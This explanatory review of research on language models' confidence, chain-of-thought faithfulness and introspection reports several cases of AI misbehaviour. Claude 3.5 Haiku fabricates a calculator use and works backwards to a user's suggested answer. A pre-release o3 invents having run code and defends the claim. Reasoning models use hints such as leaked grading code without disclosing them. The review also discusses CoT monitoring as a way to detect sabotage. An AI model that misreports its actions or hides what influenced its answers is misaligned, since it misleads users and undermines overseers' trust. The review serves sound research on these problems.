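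When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0.0 per cent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0 per cent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of 5.05 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention therefore depended much more on a model's general tendency to abstain than on whether a correct option was available. However, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge of Arctic research can't detect that the correct answer is missing, which may partly explain the small increase.

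### A warning before an agent acts

Some language models work as agents, which take actions such as clicking and typing on websites. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that invents parts of web pages. They gave it tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list.

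A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had produced any output. Many of the invented elements had names such as "Search" or "Explore", which suggests that the agent had settled on a plan that didn't fit the site. The probe may have detected that plan, and the model may have had no internal warning that the element was missing.

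Steering along a probe's direction as the agent began to name the page element corrected 85 per cent of invented actions but turned 7 per cent of valid actions into invented ones. At the study's overall rate of about 33 invented actions in every 100, that would leave about 10. But when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction therefore depended partly on how the prompt presented the actions.

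Aghzal and colleagues found no small circuit behind the inventions. Adjusting particular attention heads and MLPs corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the inventions. The information the agent used also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. A decision in the middle of a long task may draw on too many parts of the prompt to be explained by a method that compares single questions.

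### Does confidence cause abstention?

A model that abstains at the right times needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such an estimate. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice, corrected for general overconfidence. GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent correctly. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

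GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions and answered 69.1 per cent of the rest correctly. The probability recorded earlier predicted which questions it would decline far better than the questions' general difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. Around that point, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

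To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent with the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0 per cent with the strongest high-confidence steering. The added vectors were at most 6 per cent as long as the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues had used vectors about twice its length. The smaller vectors make it less likely that steering changed abstention merely by disrupting the model.

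However, the direction reflected the model's inclination to abstain as well as its confidence, because the researchers chose the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to abstaining. This makes it less surprising that adding the direction changed how often the model abstained. Steering towards high confidence also lowered accuracy on the answered questions from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent, because it made the model answer more questions without giving it any more knowledge.

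### Calibration and the confidence a model states

The confidence in that experiment came mostly from token probabilities, which chatbot users rarely see. They see stated confidence, which is well calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so that about 90 per cent of the answers given at 90 per cent confidence are right. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model stated 90 per cent confidence in all its answers and 60 per cent of them were right, the error would be 0.30.

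Calibration differs from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 99 per cent confidence in every right answer and 98 per cent in every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration. A model that was right 60 per cent of the time and always stated 60 per cent would have perfect calibration, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

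Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, called P(True). These estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint, so it depended on the information available as well as on the topic.

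### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

A model could work out its confidence while it is answering or when someone asks for it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens in Gemma 3 27B. They concentrated on two positions in the prompt, the line break right after the model's answer and the colon right before its stated confidence. At the line break, the model has no access to the later request for a rating.

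Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the confidence the model later stated. It worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

In a further test, the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a run on a low-confidence question into a run on a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so the activations there must carry information about confidence, not just about the particular answer.

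They then blocked attention between positions to trace how the information travelled. Blocking the colon's attention to the question or the answer changed the stated rating in about 10 per cent of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. With a short prompt, blocking its attention to the line break changed the rating in about 21 per cent of cases. With a longer prompt, this had no effect, possibly because the information travelled through the many tokens in between. Most of the time, then, the model seems to store an assessment just after answering and retrieve it when asked.

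Several measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the stored assessment measures how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was no better than token probabilities at identifying right answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

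### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

The stored assessment may be about something other than truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence without mentioning abstention. In a separate step, he showed each model its answer and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". He then measured how well the earlier confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

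decision–truth gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

A signal that predicts both equally well has a gap of zero. Kumaran tested four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, on two datasets each. When the models stated their confidence by choosing from labels such as "Almost certain", the gap was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For calibrated token probabilities, it was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight. The token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

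The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of truth. Suppose a model makes a noisy estimate of whether it is right, states that estimate, and abstains whenever the estimate falls below some threshold. Its stated confidence would predict its choices perfectly and its correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). In some combinations, answers with lower remaining confidence were more often right, even though the model was more likely to withhold them.

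This test uses token probabilities to measure the evidence for an answer. They are a poor measure in models that reason at length before answering, because the uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of thought. Kumaran found a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning models and benchmarks, with a median of 0.16, but the interpretation is less certain for these models.

He also probed Gemma 4 31B's internal state immediately after it had answered, before it saw the prompt offering abstention. One probe predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some difference is unsurprising, because the same network later decides whether to abstain from much the same text, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have learned. But at the end of the question, before the model answered, the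 AUROC for abstention was only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared once the model had produced an answer.

Finally, Kumaran took the direction for high stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for high token probability. Steering against the remainder made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering along it had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained without steering. He could not run this test on Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate.

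A model's stated confidence is still some evidence of whether its answer is right. But if these results hold more widely, "I am 90 per cent sure" is better read as a sign that the model will stand by its answer than as a nine in ten chance that the answer is right.

### Components that inflate confidence

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured confidence inside the model by subtracting the average logit of low ratings (0 to 30) from that of high ratings (70 to 99).

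For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's words with the correct answer and compared the two runs. They concentrated on cases where the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. They then traced this difference in confidence to connections between the model's components. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the total, reproduced most of the difference, and cutting them removed 74 to 79 per cent of the model's preference for high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten in each model were the same across datasets.

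Adjusting ten of these components cut the expected calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama. Researchers can therefore remove much of the inflation without retraining the model. But the lower error doesn't show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model that gave every answer the same low rating, matched to its overall accuracy, would also have a small calibration error.

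### Training models to report what they know

Developers could instead train a model to report its knowledge accurately. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question in one conversation and, in a separate one, say only whether they knew the answer.

The obvious score is how often the "yes" or "no" matches the result, but this favours accurate models that always say yes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7 per cent of the questions correctly and said yes to 96.3 per cent. Its reports matched its results 90.7 per cent of the time, which is less than it would have scored by saying yes to everything. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology called d′, which compares two rates:

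d′ = z(share of correctly answered questions with a "yes") − z(share of wrongly answered questions with a "yes")

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In an invented example, a model that answers yes to 80 per cent of the questions it got right and 50 per cent of those it got wrong has a d′ of 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. A model that answers yes equally often in both cases scores zero. The measured scores were 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

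To train smaller models, the researchers made many copies of each and added random noise to the copies' weights. They scored every copy on pairs of questions, moved the original model's weights towards those of the best copies, and repeated the process. A copy earned 2 points if it answered correctly and said "yes", it knew the answer. It earned 1 point if it said "no", whether its answer was right or wrong, and nothing if it said "yes" but answered wrongly. If the score had only rewarded claims that matched the results, a model could have earned full marks by answering everything wrongly and claiming to know nothing.

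| Model | d′ before and after | Accuracy before and after | Errors among questions it claimed to know, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20, 0.93 | 42.9%, 41.9% | 53.6%, 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29, 1.02 | 35.7%, 51.2% | 54.5%, 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64, 0.94 | 50.4%, 60.7% | 33.3%, 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04, 0.92 | 46.5%, 55.6% | 51.9%, 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20, 0.89 | 53.7%, 55.6% | 38.7%, 29.9% |

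A model could achieve such gains by learning to recognise famous subjects or easy questions, which is how Li and Shi explained models' claims to recognise entities. To check for this, Park and colleagues first taught a model invented facts and then trained it to report its knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its reports about the invented facts also improved, although it had not been trained to report on them. Fame can't explain that result, because the facts did not exist outside the experiment. The gains carried over to other datasets and languages.

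The trained models still gave wrong answers to between 27 and 36 per cent of the questions they claimed to know. The main test also kept the report and the answer in separate conversations, so a better report does not by itself mean that a model will abstain when a user asks the question directly.

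## A plausible explanation and a faithful one

Users can ask a model for its reasons as well as its confidence. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. A pupil who copies the answer to 36 + 59 from a neighbour's paper can still explain it by describing how to add the numbers and carry the one. That explanation is plausible and describes a method that works, but it is unfaithful because the pupil didn't use that method.

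An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped to produce that answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer. Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to write long chains. Each token in the chain becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the answer can depend on what the chain says. But the model can also draw on anything else in the prompt, and its answer may have been determined before it began to write.

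People have a similar problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things, as an onlooker would.

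AI researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, researchers also regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 16 out of 42.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

To check an explanation directly, researchers need independent evidence of how the model got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues had this for 36+59 because they had traced the sum in an attribution graph, which contained two parallel paths.

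One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for adding such a pair, which promoted sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the right answer.

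The feature for adding 6 and 9 is like an entry in a memorised table, and Haiku uses it outside arithmetic problems too. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which meant adding 36 to 1959, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998, so the feature helps determine the last digit.

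The researchers then had Haiku answer 36+59 in one word and asked how it got the result. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how Haiku produced the answer in this conversation, and found the same features as when it was given only the sum.

Part of Haiku's explanation is close to the truth, since it did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contained an estimate of the total where the explanation describes a carried 1. (The graph may have missed a carrying step.)

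Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe the method taught in school. Its own method of adding developed as training adjusted its weights to predict text better, and it had no written description of that method to imitate. Haiku could therefore become good at both without the two skills being connected.

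Haiku's reply is still useful as a justification, because a user who follows the steps can confirm that the answer is 95. It fails only as a self-report, which is what the user asked for.

### A real calculation, a guess and an answer worked backwards

Haiku's explanation of 36+59 came after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three calculations that it wrote out in a chain of thought.

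In the first, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used this to write 0.8. The written step matched the computation, so the researchers call this chain faithful.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for whether it is true. Haiku may still have used some knowledge that the graph missed, such as the fact that cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

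The third problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Haiku had to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Haiku wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, so its written steps led to the user's answer. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A reader would have little reason to suspect 0.8, because it is close to the actual cosine, which is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.

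Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed some of the model's features in this third case. Suppressing those for "4 ÷ 5 gives 0.8" or for saying "8" made Haiku less likely to write a number beginning with 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved its response away from 0.8. The user's hint was therefore one cause of the supposed cosine.

They also ran a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They changed the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem and in a version of the square-root problem that included a suggestion. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote a chain of thought that arrived at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, it always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, although its chain of thought sometimes included second-guessing.

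The three prompts were hand-picked and somewhat artificial, and the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't show why Haiku attended to the user's hint. But the cases show that faithful and unfaithful chains of thought can look alike to a reader.

### Actions that the model never took

Haiku's claim that it used a calculator is an invented action: the model said it did something it did not do. Such claims are easier to disprove than claims about internal reasoning, because a developer knows which tools the model had.

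In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, often said it had run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in the tests. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned these claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

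Transluce suggested that one cause may be the removal of o3's chains of thought from the conversation after each reply. When a user asks how o3 reached an earlier answer, the model has to describe reasoning it can no longer access. It could answer "I don't know", but an account of running code resembles what a human programmer would write.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers rarely have an attribution graph for the model they want to test, so most use a version of the changed-hint test. They add something to the prompt that should not affect the reasoning, then check whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the addition.

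Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they biased the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the biased option, but their chains of thought did not mention the bias. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the experiment is evidence against the simple picture in which the question leads to a chain of thought and the chain alone leads to the answer.

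Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question with and without a hint. The hints were of six kinds:

- the user, or someone such as a Stanford professor, suggests an answer
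- an earlier turn in the conversation shows the model itself giving an answer
- a black square marks the correct option in a series of examples, and then marks an option in the real question
- data attached to the question include an answer
- a piece of code that appears to grade the response reveals which answer it accepts
- a message says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, and gives the answer

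When a model switched to the hinted option, a second model judged whether the first model's chain of thought disclosed the hint. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model given hints switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to each of the two remaining options on 5. If switches unrelated to the hint are spread evenly, about 5 of the 30 would have happened anyway, which leaves about 25 caused by the hint. If the chain of thought discloses the hint in 10 cases, the disclosure rate is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent.

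When they used hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a newsletter article about the study. Young adds that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed chain is not more likely to be complete. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues used training that rewarded correct-looking answers, which made models exploit hints more often. The models disclosed this in less than 2 per cent of cases.

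### Disclosure rates in newer models

Young ran the six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9 per cent. A model's type of training and family predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that came from their own supposed earlier answer (35.5 per cent) or from the user's opinion (53.9 per cent).

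These rates depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and that the labels from some classifiers hardly matched for hints from the user's opinion. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore not meaningful unless the same classifier produced both figures.

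Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer that the user sees. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains and 28.6 per cent of the answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in the answer. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Answers are usually shorter than the reasoning before them, and a keyword search also counts chains that mention a hint only to dismiss it.

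Anthropic had reported in several of its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for this test to work. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. Its author used an automated research system at Redwood Research to repeat the experiment on 30 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. All 30 still followed some incorrect hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never deferred to a user's wrong opinion any more, but it followed the black square on 24 per cent of questions where the square marked a wrong option. It followed the leaked grading code far more often than any other hint.

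All 30 models were also more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of this difference came from the test's design, which counts a correct hint only on questions that the model first got wrong. If the model then solves the question on its own at the second attempt, it appears to have followed the hint without disclosing it. The author therefore excluded every question that a model got right in any of five further attempts without a hint, about 41 per cent of the total, and the median difference fell to 19 points.

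Young describes a similar asymmetry in work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to write about the conflict, whereas a right hint fits what it has already written. If so, a user is least likely to learn about an outside influence when the reasoning appears to go smoothly.

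The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints more often than most other models and rarely disclosed them, although the earlier GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. But OpenAI provides only a summary of the chain of thought, as do Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic. The hint may have appeared in the full chain and been left out of the summary, so disclosure rates based on summaries are not comparable with those for models whose full chains are visible.

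The author also failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. This time the model followed fewer incorrect hints and disclosed more of those it followed. The choice of judge explains some of the difference. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, judged the chains, the disclosure rate was close to the published one, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same chains as much more faithful. The original 39 per cent may therefore partly reflect a strict or unreliable judge. The finding that models leave out some of the hints they use doesn't depend on that figure and has held up across many more models.

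### An incomplete explanation or a false one

A chain of thought that omits a hint may still contain nothing false. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse leaving something out with saying something false. They say that anyone who calls a chain unfaithful because it leaves out the hint is assuming that a model's internal computation could be written out fully as a series of steps. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend also testing whether the written steps have a causal effect on the answer, for example by corrupting them.

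Their objection is right about what an omission can prove, but the omissions in these experiments are significant. The researchers counted only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option, and in most of those the model would have answered differently without the hint. Similarly, a doctor might give three sound medical reasons for recommending a drug but leave out a payment from the manufacturer, without which the doctor would not have chosen it. That explanation is also incomplete, and it omits something that changed the decision.

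*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes an account between the two positions. It argues that in an unfaithful chain, the model is often reasoning in the text, with the hint influencing that reasoning as it goes along, rather than purely justifying a decision already made. The paper also suggests that a hint might go unmentioned because the sentences in a chain of thought generally serve a function in reaching the answer, and mentioning the hint may serve none. Haiku's third calculation fits this account, because its final answer did follow from the written 0.8, while the text concealed where the 0.8 came from.

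The corruption tests that Zaman and Srivastava favour have produced mixed results. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of reasoning short, reworded them or inserted mistakes into them, the effect on Claude models' answers varied a great deal from task to task. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a study in which models performed almost as well after researchers removed half of the models' reasoning. This suggests that the models didn't need much of the text to reach their answers, but it doesn't show that the remaining half was unnecessary.

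Models also produce unfaithful chains of thought without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them with pairs of questions that can't have the same answer, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and supported each answer with a different line of reasoning. One such pair could be an ordinary mistake, but if a model does this repeatedly, something other than its stated reasons is probably determining its answers. Reasoning models also did this, though less often than others.

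In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers altered prompts and observed whether the answers changed. They found that some chains of thought gave a wrong cause. Others left out important parts of the model's decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

Prediction can also measure faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows Mayne and colleagues (2026) in using a second model as a predictor. The predictor receives the first model's answer to a question and predicts its answer to a slightly altered version, once with the first model's chain of thought and once without it. If the chain makes the predictions more accurate, it must contain some true information about how the first model produces its answers. Unlike the hint test, this method gives credit to a chain that is incomplete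 but informative.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer yet publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests. A full set would include tests that plant cues, tests that alter or remove written steps, and tests that reword the chain of thought to check whether its exact phrasing carries hidden information.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

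The hints in these experiments were very simple, and a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to put at least some of the work into the text, which should make the text more informative.

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, examined this possibility in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. They replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers were whole numbers, so a guess would almost never be right. They kept only the problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly when the prompt contained a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

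They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software project that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure how much a clue required written reasoning, they gave each model the clue alone, asked it to solve it without a chain of thought, and estimated the probability it assigned to the right solution. They called the clue trivial if that probability was 99 per cent or more, and said it required a chain of thought if the probability was 1 per cent or less. The three clues they took from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

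METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, while the relaxed one only requires it to write out every major step of its reasoning. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". If the model claims it saw these numbers in a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, its chain of thought is faithful only in the relaxed sense. If it attributes the number 23 to divine inspiration, its chain of thought is faithful in neither sense.

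The models were often unfaithful under the strict definition, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed one, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required a chain of thought. The relaxed definition allows a false story about where the numbers came from, as long as the arithmetic is visible. It suits someone who wants to detect what a model is doing, but the false story would still mislead a user who wants to know why the model gave an answer.

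In METR's second experiment, OpenAI's o3 read each problem with the model's reasoning and output, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. o3 correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those without. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. A chain of thought can therefore reveal a shortcut that the model doesn't acknowledge, perhaps because the reasoning contains no real solution to the problem.

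This accuracy would be less impressive if the behaviour were rare. If models used a clue in 100 out of 10,000 runs, the detector would catch about 99 of them but raise about 376 false alarms. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. That prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than usual, although modest attempts to make them hide their reasoning did not change the results.

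Emmons and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models, which were more open about complex hints than about simple ones. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated one of their experiments on newer models from several developers. Those newer models rarely followed the complex hints, and when they did, they reasoned about them openly.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's researchers used probes of models' internal activity to detect when a model had settled on its final answer. They found that models often kept writing reasoning after that point, though how often depended on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model once the probe detected an answer saved up to 68 per cent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The later reasoning may be a sound argument for the answer, but the model was no longer using it to decide.

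OpenAI's researchers argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that for most practical purposes a chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful. They care more about monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the text to identify particular kinds of behaviour. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company says monitoring chains of thought can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This is a reasonable standard for a developer looking for sabotage, but a patient who asks a chatbot why it suggested a diagnosis needs the stated reasons to be the real ones.

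The argument from necessary reasoning also depends on what models cannot do without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of the tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. The length of the tasks they can complete with one has grown faster, so the hardest tasks should still require written reasoning. But a later model may be able to use a clue without written reasoning even if a model in 2025 could not.

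## When a self-report draws on the state it describes

Models' self-reports are sometimes wrong, but some do draw on the state they describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of adding 36 and 59 that it had not used, whereas Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence drew partly on an assessment it had stored just after answering. To find out whether a self-report draws on an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is and whether changing it would change the report. Some therefore create the state themselves, by adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations or by training the model to have preferences that nobody could guess.

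### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. (Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic, was also the first author of the Haiku study.) A report can fail any one of them while doing well on the others:

- Accuracy: the description is correct. Suppose a model has an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and always states a figure 20 points higher. Its report depends on the estimate but is wrong.
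- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it says so because its developers trained it to, and it has not inspected its own architecture.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written. If a researcher steers a model towards some topic, the model may notice after a few sentences that it keeps returning to it. The report is correct and the steering caused it, but anyone reading the text could have said the same.
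- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as most replies to that question would, and add "love" only because that word has become the most probable.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. He tests for it indirectly by asking questions whose answers the state alone would not produce. Pushing a model towards the word "love" can make it complete a sentence about love, but would not normally make it say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought. The criteria concern only what a model can do, and Lindsey takes no position on whether models have experiences.

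### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment has four steps:

1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, records the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracts the average over many other words. The remaining vector represents what is specific to that word.
2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
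3. He multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The text of the prompt stays the same.
4. He compares the replies with those from control trials, in which he injects nothing.

A second model judged the replies and counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported noticing a thought, and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the tested model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

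Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and several newer generations have since come out. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and the others succeeded less often. He recorded no false alarms from any of the nine in 100 control trials.

When Opus 4.1 claims to detect an injected thought in this set-up, it is probably right, but a denial is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model identifies 10 of the injections and denies detecting anything in the other 90 trials. All 10 of its claims would be right, but 40 of its 90 denials would be wrong.

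Opus 4.1's performance depended heavily on the layer, and it did best when Lindsey injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network. After injections in later layers, it sometimes reported the concept only after writing the word. In one reply it denied detecting anything, wrote "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported a thought about amphitheatres. That report fails the internality criterion because the model could have inferred the concept from its own text.

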